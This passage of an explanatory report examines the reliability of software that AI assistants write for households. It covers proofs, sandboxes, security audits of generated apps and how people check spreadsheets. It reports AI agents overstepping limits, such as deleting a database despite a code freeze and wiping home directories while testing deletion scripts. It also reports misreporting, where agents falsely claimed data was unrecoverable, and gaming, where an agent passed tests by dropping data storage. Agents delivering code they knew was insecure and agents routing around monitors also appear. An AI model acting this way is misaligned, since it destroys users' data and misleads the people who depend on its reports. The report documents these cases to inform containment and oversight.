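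For the bill splitter, the largest omission is still the standing charge. If the specification omits the user's wish about it, the flatmate who stays home overpays by 3.00 even when the code is proved to meet the specification.

The proof also covers only the function that splits the bill. Other code has to read the total from an email, collect the nights and show each person an amount. If that code lists the names in one order and the nights in another, people can be charged for someone else's nights. If it calls the function for a month when the flat was empty, it breaks the precondition and the proof doesn't apply.

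Verified code usually relies on libraries that nobody has verified. If the bill splitter uses a calendar library that counts the day of departure as a night, it will divide the bill using the wrong number of nights, even if its own code has been proved correct. The programmer can write a specification for the library, but unless someone proves that the library meets it, the verifier assumes that it does.

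Proving that a program gives the right output doesn't show that it is fast enough either. In Breen and colleagues' *AxDafny* (2026), an agent produced verified solutions to 52 of 100 medium contest problems. When the researchers compiled these to Python and ran the contest's tests, 44 were too slow, two used too much memory and six passed. A household would rarely notice this in a program for three flatmates, but it might in one that sorts 50,000 photographs.

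A specification can also omit other things that people take for granted. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) describes a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The altered database passed every test. A proof would have ruled out the change only if the specification had required the data to be kept.

### Is it worth proving a small program?

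The effort of producing a proof is no longer much of an argument against it. A programmer reports in the forum post *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark* that they translated 26 of the benchmark's specifications into SPARK, a language made for verification. A model small enough to run on the programmer's home computer solved 25 of them. The programmer also had to add a check that rejects any program for which the verifier had nothing to prove, after mistakenly accepting one.

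Lorica goes further and argues, based on a conversation with Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, that proofs could make AI programming faster. One example is lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a file always gives back the original. An agent can rewrite such a program to make it faster, and as long as the proof still checks, nobody has to worry that the new version damages files.

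This would suit a household tool that keeps changing. Each time the bill splitter changes, its record of successful runs becomes less informative, but the verifier can recheck the two rules for every possible bill. Eisele (2026) tried this in *Formal Verification for AI-Generated Java* with a single rule, that inventory stock never becomes negative. Eisele wanted a check that would outlast the conversation in which the agent wrote the code.

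But most of the benefit comes from having the rules, and there are simpler ways to use them. A property-based test can check both rules on thousands of random bills. For a program this small, a computer could even try every combination of three flatmates staying 0 to 31 nights each and a total up to 1,000.00. That makes about 3.3 billion combinations, which would take under an hour at a million a second. Unlike a proof, this also tests the libraries the function uses, though it leaves out refunds, larger bills and a fourth flatmate.

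The program can also check both rules at the end of every run and stop with an error message if either fails. Then no flatmate would receive a share that breaks a rule, even if the code has a bug. A proof adds only the guarantee that the program will never have to stop for this reason. That guarantee matters a lot in an aircraft, but in the flat, somebody would just ask the assistant to fix the program and run it again.

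A proof is more useful when stopping the program would come too late or the output doesn't reveal the problem. A script that moves photographs between disks might delete an original before detecting that the copy is damaged. A program that handles passwords might send one to the wrong place and still display the right result. For such programs, a rule like "never delete a file until an identical copy exists" is short enough for the user to read and approve in plain language. The assistant can write the proof, but the proof still relies on an unverified description of how the disks behave.

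## Incidents and safeguards: limiting the damage a faulty program can do

Tests and proofs make a program less likely to go wrong, while containment limits the harm when it does, even if nobody anticipated the bug. The main tool is a *sandbox*, an environment that limits which files, networks and accounts a program can reach. Several people have described in detail what happened when an assistant had access to more than it needed.

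### The Replit database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app on Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs programs from a conversation. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) draws on Lemkin's blog about the experience. The app and its database of business contacts were both on Replit, according to a Fast Company report quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. So the agent that wrote the code could also run commands on the live data.

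Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", but on the ninth day the database was gone. Tom's Hardware reproduces part of the exchange that followed, in which the agent confirmed that it had deleted the data despite his instruction, "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission". The agent said the lost data included records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that nothing could bring the data back. Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and recovered the data, according to Vanlightly's *Remediation*. The Stack pointed out that Replit's own documentation described a rollback to an earlier checkpoint, including database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the problem with the freeze. Dhaka Stream reported that he promised a refund, an investigation and a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

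The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the agent still had the access needed to violate it. Replit also began to separate the development database from the live one, which protects the live data even when an agent ignores its instructions.

### A script that was supposed to delete safely

A case from August 2026, described in *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026), is closer to a one-off program. The developer Sebastien Guillemot was tired of AI agents filling up `/tmp`, a folder for temporary files, and asked Claude Fable for a way to clean up after them. Guillemot found the first script too complicated. Fable then began an unrequested critical review of its own design, and a safety filter twice moved the work to another model, the last time to Claude Opus 4.8.

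Opus 4.8 noticed that deleting the contents of `/tmp` might also delete files outside it, because the folder could contain symbolic links, which are entries that point to something stored elsewhere. The model wrote a script that was meant to delete only inside `/tmp`. To test the script, the model ran it on Guillemot's home directory, the folder that holds a user's personal files, expecting it to block the deletion.

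The script deleted the home directory, and the only thing it failed to delete was `/tmp`. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports the loss of 700 gigabytes, including a week's work. Many of the files were also on GitHub, a website that stores code, and Codex pieced others together from fragments on the disk. But Guillemot had used that working environment for years and had to rebuild it.

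The model tested a sensible property, that the script never deletes anything outside `/tmp`. But it ran the test on real files, where a failed test deletes the files it was meant to protect. A dummy home directory with three worthless files would have exposed the same bug.

### What these reports can establish

In most of the other known cases, the damage came from a command the assistant ran while working, rather than from a program it had handed over. The danger is similar because in both cases code that nobody has used before runs on real data.

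Reports like these can show that a kind of harm is possible, and often how it happened. In July 2026, several people reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had deleted their files. One of them, the investor Matt Shumer, stopped the command only after it had removed most of the files in his home directory, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*. Programs find the home directory through a setting called HOME. According to Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, the model tried to point this setting at a temporary folder and then deleted the real home directory by mistake (quoted in Willison, 2026). Knowing the cause allowed OpenAI to fix the problem, and Codex now checks the target of a deletion before carrying it out, according to Renascence.

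Sottiaux said that the deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access and switched off its sandbox. Vaughan (2026) says in *The Agentic Blast Radius* that no reported deletion happened behind the sandbox or the approval prompts. A working sandbox would produce this pattern, but the evidence would be stronger if anyone had published how many people used each setting.

We can't tell from the reports how often such losses happen. Sottiaux's "handful of reports" might come from ten thousand runs with full access or from a hundred million. The number of reports is also a poor guide to the number of losses. If one owner in a hundred posts about a loss, ten posts would mean a thousand losses. And people are more likely to notice an empty disk than three photographs missing out of 5,000.

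### How a sandbox separates a program from the computer

An operating system runs each program as a separate *process* with its own memory, so a crash in a bill-splitting program can't corrupt the browser. This separation adds almost no overhead. But a process normally has all the rights of the user who started it, including the right to delete that user's files. macOS and Linux can restrict a process further, with rules about which folders it may read or change and whether it may use the network. The system checks these rules when the program opens a file or a connection, so calculations run at full speed. Most of the effort goes into writing the rules, because rules that are too strict stop the program from working.

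A *container* gives a program its own view of the machine, with its own folders, network and list of running programs. The program can't see the user's other folders unless the user shares them with the container. In *An Updated Performance Comparison of Virtual Machines and Linux Containers* (2014), Felter, Ferreira and colleagues found that containers had almost no effect on the speed of calculations or memory access. The user has to install the container software. All containers on a machine share its kernel, so a kernel flaw can affect them all.

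Docker, which sells container software, recommends this kind of isolation in its account of a December 2025 incident. A developer asked Claude's command-line tool to clean up an old project, and the tool wiped the home directory of the developer's Mac. Docker has a product to promote, but its reasoning is sound, because a container holding only the old project would have limited the loss to that project.

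*Virtual machines* separate programs more strongly, because each one is a simulated computer with its own kernel. They used to start slowly and use a lot of memory. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes a small virtual machine that Amazon built so that many customers' programs could share one physical computer. It starts running its program in less than 125 milliseconds. It uses about 3 megabytes of memory beyond what the program and its kernel need, compared with about 131 for QEMU, an older and more general alternative. With so little overhead, an assistant's maker can give every program a fresh machine and discard it afterwards.

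*WebAssembly* is a format for compiled programs that has no instruction for opening a file or a network connection. A program in this format can use only the memory reserved for it and the functions supplied by the software that runs it. Programs can run slower in this format. In *Not So Fast*, Jangda, Powers and colleagues (2019) ran a standard set of demanding programs and found that they were on average 45% slower in Firefox, and 55% slower in Chrome, than as ordinary programs. At the Chrome rate, splitting a bill would take about 0.16 seconds instead of 0.1.

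Browsers also confine ordinary web pages, which can't open a file on the computer unless the user selects it. A browser is probably the most practical sandbox for a household, because everyone already has one and an assistant can write the bill splitter as a single page. But a page can usually send data to other computers, so the browser alone doesn't keep the flat's bills private.

All of these sandboxes are themselves software and can fail, so a user still needs backups of anything that matters.

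### The bill splitter in a sandbox

The bill splitter needs to read one folder of bills and write its results. It needs no network. With Docker's software installed, this command runs it under those limits:

```
docker run --rm --network none \
  -v "$PWD/household/bills:/bills:ro" \
  -v "$PWD/household/shares:/shares" \
  -v "$PWD/split.py:/split.py:ro" \
  python:3.13 python /split.py
```

The first line switches off the network. The next three pass in the bills, a folder for the results and the program itself. The letters `ro` stand for "read only", so the program can't change the bills or its own code. A user doesn't have to understand the command, since the assistant can write it, but should be able to get a plain answer about what the program can change. Here it can change only the folder called shares. A bug could still ruin old results in that folder or fill the disk with new ones.

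A sandbox limits the harm a program can do outside itself, but it doesn't correct wrong answers. The program will still divide the standing charge by nights, so the flatmate who stays home will still overpay by 3.00.

### What two assistants do

Codex and Claude Code both use the operating system's restrictions on processes. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex normally lets commands change files only in the project's folder, blocks their network access, and asks the user before going beyond these limits. Full access removes the limits. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that OpenAI responded to the July deletions partly by steering more users towards the safer settings.

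Claude Code has mainly relied on asking permission before it runs a command that might change something. In October 2025, Anthropic added an optional sandbox, described in its post *Beyond permission prompts*. As released, the sandbox let commands write only to the project's folder and contact only approved websites, though they could still read most files on the computer. It reduced permission requests by 84% in Anthropic's own use. Fewer requests can also improve safety, because a person who has to approve dozens of harmless commands is likely to stop reading them or turn on full access.

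These limits apply only while the assistant is working. If the user later double-clicks the finished bill splitter, it runs with all of the user's permissions, unless the assistant has also supplied a command like the one above. Someone who keeps a program for years will run it this way far more often than the assistant ran it while working on it.

### Programs that need real files and accounts

Some programs are harder to sandbox than the bill splitter. A program that renames photographs eventually has to change the real photographs, and one that invites wedding guests has to send email. A sandbox that prevented this would make the program useless, which is a serious objection to relying on sandboxes alone. But there are several ways to give a program real access and still limit the damage.

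One safeguard is to grant a program only the access its task needs. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental companies use to run their business. Crane, the founder, says in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the deletion took nine seconds and included the backups stored with the database. According to the account of Railway, which hosted the database, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent was trying to fix something unrelated when it found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The token gave access to everything in the account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project, or to one environment within it, such as a test version, but its setup process had made the broadest kind the easiest to create.

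If the bill splitter has to collect bills from email, giving it the password to the whole mailbox would be the equivalent mistake. The user could instead have the mail program save the energy company's messages to a folder and let the bill splitter read that folder.

Another way is to work on a copy. The photograph script can rename copies of all the photographs, and the user can delete the originals after looking through the result. It is important that the program can't reach the originals. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) reports a case from September 2026 in which a developer told Claude Code to change only a copy of a project. The copy contained a Windows directory junction, which works much like a symbolic link, and about 48,000 original files disappeared in 103 seconds. Nobody has independently verified the case. If the program had run in a container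 that held only the copy, it could not have reached the originals through the junction.

A *dry run* shows what a program would do without doing it. Guillemot's script could have printed the files it was about to delete, and the first line would have revealed the problem. If a script is going to rename thousands of photographs, a list of 5,000 new names is too long to read, so the script should also print a summary, for example that it will rename 4,998 photographs, delete none, and give two the same name. The real run might still differ from the preview. To avoid this, the program can save its plan to a file, and a second, very short program can carry out exactly that plan. Similarly, Railway applies changes made through its website only after the user has seen them and pressed a button.

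Finally, the user can make changes reversible. A *snapshot* records the state of a folder or database at one moment so that the user can return to it. In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor in Chicago, asked Claude to renumber the pages of some old lecture notes and came back from lunch to find that it had deleted a year of notes and the current syllabus. Claude told him that the files could not be restored, in a message that PC Format's *Masz prawo być zły* (2026) quotes in Polish. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the files could be restored because Dropbox, where they were stored, keeps earlier versions.

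Railway recovered the PocketOS data, although the assistant's command had made the backups disappear from view. As in Lemkin's case, the assistant was wrong about whether recovery was possible, so a user who is told that data is gone should check with the service that stores it. Railway then changed its system so that every deletion, including one made by a program, can be reversed for 48 hours. A backup is much safer where the program can't delete it. Claude Code keeps checkpoints, but Anthropic warns in its documentation that they cover only the assistant's direct edits to files, not changes made by commands it runs, such as deletions.

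The time limit on recovery also matters. A 48-hour window is enough for an empty database, which somebody notices at once. But if the bill splitter overwrites last year's results, the flatmates may not notice until someone moves out and asks for the figures. For a program that runs once a month, it makes sense to keep a snapshot from before each run for at least a year. Snapshots of a folder of bills take up almost no space.

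Another approach is to put a monitor between the assistant and its tools to block individual dangerous actions. The evidence for this is mixed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies. In one, monitoring reduced a household agent's unsafe actions by 65%. In another, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents that handle transactions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of their main findings as very low, and the transaction result comes from a single study. That study also concerns agents that choose their next step as they go, whereas a finished bill splitter that can't open a file doesn't try another route. This is a reason to have the assistant write a fixed program and contain that program,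 rather than let the assistant redo the job every month with access to everything.

Restoring a snapshot can't undo a sent email or a bank transfer. For these, the program can prepare the action and leave the last step to a person. The wedding script can save a hundred drafts, and the user can read three of them before pressing send. The bill splitter can write the payment requests without access to anybody's bank account. If the flatmates want automatic payments, they can ask the bank to set a monthly limit that the program can't raise. With a limit of 60.00 per person, the bank would block a 45.00 payment that a misplaced decimal point had turned into 4,500.00, but the 3.00 error would still go through every month.

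## Audits of deployed programs: what is wrong with generated apps in use

Suppose the user puts the bill splitter on the web so that the other flatmates can enter their own nights. A sandbox on the user's laptop no longer helps, because strangers can reach the program and its data. Several groups have searched generated apps in use for *vulnerabilities*, which are bugs that an attacker can exploit.

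### Two hundred apps

The most thorough search is by Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*. They found 74,800 projects by searching GitHub for traces that Claude Code and Lovable leave behind, such as a `.claude` settings folder. They dropped projects that were very small, very large or barely documented, and kept the rest only if an AI had made the first version and at least 90% of all changes, measured both by number and by lines of code. This left 9,041 apps. The typical app had about 8,000 lines of code and took eight days to develop. About 96% were web apps, and 984 of those were running at a public address. The researchers picked 200 of these at random.

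Two AI agents, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, audited every app twice, with a different set of security instructions each time. They produced 11,150 reports of possible vulnerabilities, many of them duplicates. After merging the duplicates and dropping any flaw that an AI hadn't introduced, the researchers had 2,125 candidates. Another agent checked whether an attacker could reach each flaw, partly by trying a harmless attack on the live app, and kept 1,287. Two of the researchers then reviewed these and accepted 1,186.

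Of the 200 apps, 182 (91.0%) had at least one vulnerability, and the typical vulnerable app had six. The researchers rated 66% of the vulnerabilities as high or critical. Broken access control, where an app lets people see or change things they shouldn't, was the largest group at 29%. Injection, where an app treats text from a visitor as code, made up 17%, and faulty logins made up another 15%.

The agents probably didn't miss much. Two outside experts reviewed 20 of the apps without seeing the agents' reports and found nothing new, although by the 3/n rule this only puts the miss rate below 15%. The agents also found 96% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure app.

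It is less clear how much of this is due to AI. Deng and colleagues did not audit human-written apps in the same way, so the 91% doesn't show that beginners do worse with an assistant than without one.

Small apps had fewer vulnerabilities in total but more per line of code. The 15 apps with up to 5,000 lines had 0.85 per thousand lines, compared with 0.22 in apps with more than 20,000. At the higher rate, about one in six 200-line bill splitters would have a vulnerability. The share could be lower for programs with no login and no visitors, and higher for programs of that length with both.

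### How the vulnerabilities got in

Deng and colleagues also worked out how each vulnerability arose, from the code, its comments and the history of changes. They sorted the causes into eight groups:

| What went wrong | Share of vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| The code broke a security rule that the request never stated | 55.5% |
| The agent designed the app as a demonstration, with dummy security | 14.7% |
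| The agent added a protection in one place but not in others that needed it | 9.3% |
| The agent got rid of an error by weakening a protection | 8.4% |
| The agent left a necessary step to the user | 6.1% |
| The agent marked code as temporary and never finished it | 4.2% |
| The agent relied on something that doesn't exist, such as an invented function | 1.1% |
| The instructions themselves asked for something unsafe | 0.8% |

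One app's login page is an example of temporary code. The program takes an email address and a password, then looks up the user by email. Where it should check the password, there is only a note to add the check once the database has a password field. The next line logs the person in, so anyone who knows a user's email address can get into that user's account with any password. The app's owner won't notice, because the login works for someone who types the right password.

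The unstated rules matter most. Someone who asks for a page where flatmates can enter which nights they are home is unlikely to add that strangers must not be able to read it. This request is incomplete, like the one that left out the standing charge, but an assistant can fill this gap more easily because hardly anyone wants strangers to know when they are away, whereas flats may disagree about the standing charge.

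Steps left to the user can fail even when the agent's code works as intended. One app saved backups of its database in the project folder, and the agent assumed the user would exclude them when publishing the code. The user didn't, and the backups, which contained people's names, email addresses and scrambled passwords, ended up on GitHub.

### Asking again in a different way

To find out what prevents these flaws, Deng and colleagues recreated the situations in which 70 of them arose. They restored each project to its state before the flaw, asked an agent for the same feature again, and checked whether the same or a similar flaw came back. The baseline was a short request in everyday language to GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-sized OpenAI model. Seven other settings each changed one thing about the baseline. The researchers made three attempts per flaw in each of the eight settings, for a total of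 1,680 runs.

| Setting | Runs in which the flaw returned |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 25.7% |
| Request adds that the code should be ready for production | 11.0% |
| Agent has an extra set of security instructions | 11.9% |
| Request adds that the code should be well structured | 22.9% |
| Request adds that the agent should review its changes | 23.8% |
| Request gives detailed technical instructions | 45.7% |
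| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 39.5% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 26.2% |

Asking for production-ready code cut the rate of the flaw by more than half. Asking the agent to review its changes made almost no difference: the flaw returned in 50 of 210 runs instead of 54, which could easily be chance. The detailed requests did much worse than the short one. The researchers concluded from the agents' records that detailed instructions led the agent to follow the request more literally and use less of its own judgement about security. A user who pastes in technical instructions without understanding them may therefore get a less secure program.

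The researchers chose situations in which an agent had already made a security mistake, so the baseline figure doesn't mean that an assistant makes one in a quarter of its tasks. They also counted only the return of the original flaw or one like it, and a production-ready version might have had new flaws they didn't count.

Whether a flaw appeared also depended on chance. In 22% of the combinations of flaw and setting, the flaw appeared in only one or two of three identical attempts. A second version of a program may therefore be safe where the first isn't. But comparing their outputs on ordinary inputs wouldn't show which one is safe, since both versions of the login page let the owner in.

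In 90 of the 434 runs in which a flaw returned (20.7%), the agent recognised the risk but still delivered the insecure code, often adding only a warning or a comment. Deng and colleagues suggest that an agent shouldn't be able to finish a task while such a risk is unresolved. Until assistants work that way, a user should treat a security warning as a reason to stop and ask for a fix.

### Databases that anyone can read

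Many Lovable apps keep their data with Supabase, a company that hosts databases. The app runs in the visitor's browser and sends requests straight to the database with a publicly visible key. This design is safe only if the database has *row-level security*, rules that set which rows of a table each visitor may read or change. Without them, a visitor can alter a request to retrieve the whole table. In the bill splitter, that would expose every flatmate's name, nights and payments.

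In March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked at the rival company Replit, noticed inadequate database access rules on a site made with Lovable. He and a colleague then wrote a script that visited 1,645 projects from Lovable's showcase (Palmer, 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*). In 170 of them (10.3%), it found database addresses with inadequate rules. Some exposed names, phone numbers, payment details or passwords for other services. The script checked only home pages and never logged in, so the real share was probably higher. On one site, Palmer could also write to the database, and he added a record that marked him as having paid.

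Lovable introduced a security scan in April 2025, but according to Palmer it checked only whether a database table had any rule, not whether the rule was right. A verifier that accepts an empty specification has much the same weakness. Palmer published the vulnerability at the end of May. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), a Spanish government catalogue entry, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the US entry, marks it as disputed because Lovable holds that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting the data in their own app. That may be right as a matter of contract, but people who use Lovable because they can't program are poorly equipped to write database rules or notice that they are missing.

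The same mistake appeared on a much larger site in January 2026. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, and its founder said publicly that he hadn't written any of its code. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, reports that the firm's researchers found the database key within minutes of browsing the site and that row-level security was missing. They could read 1.5 million access tokens, each enough to take over an agent's account, along with 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages, some of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts.

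Moltbook's team responded quickly, but the repair took four rounds of fixes over just under three hours. After two rounds, strangers could still edit any post on the site. After the third, Wiz discovered another table with 29,000 email addresses. An owner who asks an assistant to fix a leak like this should also ask it to check every other table, for write access as well as read access.

Other apps are open because nobody made them private. Red Access, an Israeli security firm, reports in an article for The Hacker News (2026) that its survey found more than 380,000 publicly accessible sites and files on the leading vibe-coding platforms. About 5,000 looked like company apps, and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data without basic access controls. TechTarget gives matching figures, but Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) says that all 5,000 contained sensitive data.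 Red Access's lower figure is safer to use, since the firm sells a product for this problem and has no reason to understate it.

Axios confirmed that several of the apps were open, including one with a Brazilian bank's internal financial information. Researchers told Axios that some platforms made apps public unless the user changed a setting. The platforms objected that a public app isn't evidence of a breach. Base44 said the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose, and Lovable said the report it received had no addresses to check.

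One of the exposed apps was a planner for a couple's holiday in Belgium, with their hotel and dinner reservations. This planner is much closer to a household program than an app containing a bank's accounts is, and a burglar could use it to learn when the couple will be away. Red Access counted company apps, so its survey does not estimate how many private planners like this are open to anyone.

The rates in these studies were 91% of apps in the full audit, 10% in Palmer's scan and about 0.5% in Red Access's survey. They are compatible because each study counted something different. Deng and colleagues counted any vulnerability they could find by reading the code. Palmer looked for one kind of mistake from the outside, and Red Access counted company apps that already had sensitive data in full view. For a household that wants to know whether its own web app has a security flaw, the audit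 is the best guide, while the other two better indicate how often a stranger could easily find a problem.

### Programs that get worse as they run

A program can also pass all its tests and then deteriorate while it runs, which engineers call *software aging*. This usually happens because the program keeps things it no longer needs, such as old records in memory or temporary files on disk. It matters for a program that was meant to be temporary but that somebody leaves running for months.

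*Software Aging in LLM-Generated Applications* (Santos, Vitagliano and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve programs written by AI tools. Bolt (in JavaScript), ChatGPT (in Python) and Gemini (in Rust) each wrote four small services: one that turns pictures into an animation, one that stores credit card numbers, one that monitors a computer's processes, and one that checks whether other services are online. The researchers had the tool replace any program that failed the functional tests, then sent each program a constant stream of requests for 48 hours.

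Memory use rose steadily in 11 of the 12 cases, by between 1.3 and 4.4 megabytes an hour. In seven cases the programs also responded more slowly and handled fewer requests over time, though the change was often slight. At the highest rate, a program would take about 11 weeks of constant load to use up 8 gigabytes.

The researchers then used analysis tools and an AI reviewer to look for likely causes in the code. Two of the credit card programs and all three availability checkers kept adding records without any limit or way to remove old ones. The JavaScript picture converter could leave uploaded files behind when a conversion failed. These faults are only a plausible explanation for the measurements, because the researchers measured the memory of the whole computer, including the operating system, and the test repeated a small set of inputs that may not have triggered every fault.

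Santos and colleagues also ran three comparable open-source Python programs written by people under the same load, and memory grew faster in each of them than in the AI-written Python version. In the picture converter, it grew by 8.2 megabytes an hour in the human-written program and 3.7 in the AI-written one. The programs weren't exact equivalents, but the comparison gives no sign that AI-written code is especially prone to aging.

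A bill splitter that starts once a month, writes three figures and stops can't age in this way, because the operating system takes back its memory when it stops, though any files it leaves on the disk remain. If it runs continuously as a web page on a small home computer, it may slow down after some months. Thousands of short tests would not have predicted this if each one started the program afresh. The simplest remedy is to restart the program every night. An assistant can also run it under load for two days before handing it over, which costs little more than the electricity.

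### What audits of public apps leave out

Deng and colleagues audited only public apps, whose code and running programs were open to anyone. They also excluded projects with fewer than 500 lines of code or fewer than ten recorded changes, which would rule out most household scripts. A private script has fewer potential attackers, and Schneier argues that they usually have no copy of its code. The script loses that protection if its owner shares it, and Schneier notes that attackers will be able to download and study any instant software that ends up in a shared library.

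Private scripts have similar flaws, however. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026) compared three models' versions of the same small automation tools, including scripts that send email, watch folders and collect data from websites. The models made mostly the same mistakes, and only three vulnerabilities were unique to one model. Every email script was open to template injection, in which text meant only to fill a gap in a message, such as a guest's name, can act as an instruction to the program. Every folder-watching script mishandled symbolic links, the same problem Guillemot's cleanup script was meant to avoid.

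An attacker can attack a single-user script without reaching it directly if the script reads text written by strangers. For example, a bill splitter that collects bills from an inbox handles text from anyone who knows the email address. A script that reads only the owner's files doesn't have this problem.

Email scripts from all three models also had overly broad error handling, which catches every kind of error and may let the program carry on. This can hurt the owner even without an attacker. If a script for emailing wedding invitations fails to send four out of a hundred and hides the errors, the owner may find out only when those four guests don't reply.

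None of the audits counted ordinary wrong results. The missing cent and the standing charge would not have been among the 1,186 vulnerabilities, because neither helps an attacker. The audits probably also overstate the danger that attackers pose to a private script.

### Sharing what audits find

One model may write bill splitters for ten thousand households. The programs will differ, but if the model tends to make the same mistakes, an audit of a few hundred could help the rest. The assistant's maker could then do some of the work that a community of users does for a popular app.

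There is good evidence that models repeat their mistakes. The three models that wrote automation scripts made the same errors, and *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) reports that each of six models had its own typical set of flaws, which it repeated across unrelated kinds of app. So a maker that finds a flaw in a generated booking site has reason to look for it in generated bill splitters too. Attackers can do the same. This weakens Schneier's point that the diversity of instant software protects it, since many different programs can share a flaw if the same model wrote them.

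AI auditors are also good enough to be useful. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) reports that they have found previously unknown flaws even in code that experts had already attacked or tested heavily, and argues that they should do as well on generated code. The PHP flaws are another example. The paper also cites work in which AI repairs were inconsistent and sometimes introduced new problems, so a program needs testing after an audit as well as before.

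Cost is less of an obstacle to auditing than it used to be. Deng and colleagues' audit of 200 apps used 2.85 billion tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and 128 hours of computing, or about 14 million tokens and 39 minutes per app. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, each audit would cost about $14, and a 200-line program should need far fewer tokens than an 8,000-line app. A company like Lovable, with 170,000 new projects a day, would still need about 2.4 trillion tokens daily to audit them all. It might instead audit a sample, then search the remaining projects only for the flaws it had found.

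The audit also suggests how much of this could be done without experts. After the agents had removed duplicates, only 56% of the candidates were real vulnerabilities, and a household would struggle to tell which. But of the candidates that the agent managed to exploit, the researchers accepted 92%. A user could reasonably ask an assistant to repair everything on a list filtered this way without understanding each item.

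Schneier makes an economic case for defensive AIs to share the flaws they find. Attackers can already spread the cost of finding a flaw over many targets, while defenders who don't share have to pay for their own research each time. With sharing, a discovery by one AI can quickly protect everyone with the affected software. Schneier also imagines a market in which the others pay whoever finds a flaw and writes the repair.

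Each one-off program is different, so a repair to one household's bill splitter won't fit another's. People have to share a description of the mistake instead, which each household's assistant can look for in its own program. A script that has sat on somebody's laptop for two years won't benefit from that description unless its owner or a scheduled task asks an assistant to check it again.

Makers could pool failure reports in the same way. Suppose 3,000 of the ten thousand bill splitters crash if the flat was empty that month, and each household has one empty month in ten years. About 25 would crash in an average month, so the maker could see a pattern that no single owner would. The labels that Windows uses to group crashes wouldn't work for 3,000 programs with different code, so a model would have to group the reports by the underlying mistake, such as "divides by a total that can be zero".

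The strongest objection to all this is privacy. A crash report that includes the input would show the assistant's maker that the flat was empty in August. Audits need the code, which may contain passwords, and reports of wrong results often make sense only alongside the user's original request. A collection of such material is also an attractive target for attackers. According to Borecraft (2026), until April 2026 other people could read the chat histories and source code of older Lovable projects, including any passwords in the code. Lovable at first said chats in public projects were meant to be visible, but later reversed the change that had made them readable.

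A maker can avoid much of this by collecting less. The assistant could run the audit on the user's own computer and send only the type of mistake and the type of program, with no names, amounts or code. Short labels were enough for most of Microsoft's crash reports. The user should be able to refuse, and to read each report before it is sent. Schneier also warns that attackers will try to infiltrate and mislead the networks that defensive AIs use to communicate. A false repair that spread through such a network could damage thousands of programs at once, so each household's assistant should test a repair before applying it.

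Pooling might even help with the standing charge, which no audit for vulnerabilities would find. If a few hundred users go back and tell the assistant that everyone should pay an equal part of the charge, its maker can teach it to ask about this when someone wants to split an energy bill, including people who had never thought about standing charges. But this depends on the earlier users having checked their shares and noticed that they were wrong.

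## Studies of people: what users notice when they check their own software

People without programming training have checked their own calculations in spreadsheets for decades, and researchers have measured how well they do it.

### Errors in spreadsheets

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) collects detailed audits of 85 spreadsheets in real use, most of them by commercial auditors. Auditors found errors in 94% of the spreadsheets. This figure depends on how thoroughly they looked. An earlier collection, *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), reports errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets, but most of the older audits in it used methods unlikely to catch most errors. Many errors also do little harm. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports that only about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper".

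Any one spreadsheet cell is unlikely to contain an error, but a final figure can depend on many cells. Inspectors who counted errors found them in 1.2% to 2.5% of cells, and the average error rate in laboratory experiments with 967 people was 3.9% of cells. If each cell has a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error is 40% for 25 cells and 87% for 100.

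These rates describe people typing formulas, so they don't tell us how often an assistant makes mistakes. Panko's figures on finding errors are more useful here, because a person still checks the one-off program. In nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants, people inspecting a spreadsheet found 60% of the errors on average. One experiment tested experienced spreadsheet developers on 14 errors. For each of the seven hardest errors, fewer than 40% of the developers found it, and fewer than 60% found even the simplest. In another experiment, experience made inspectors faster but no better at finding errors.

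Several people find more errors than one person does. In an experiment by Panko, individuals caught 63% of the errors in a spreadsheet and teams of three caught 83%. If three people missed errors independently, they would catch 1 − 0.37³, or 95%. The team members therefore probably tended to miss the same errors, much as Knight and Leveson's students tended to make the same mistakes. Having all three flatmates check the shares would help, but less than it would if they missed errors independently.

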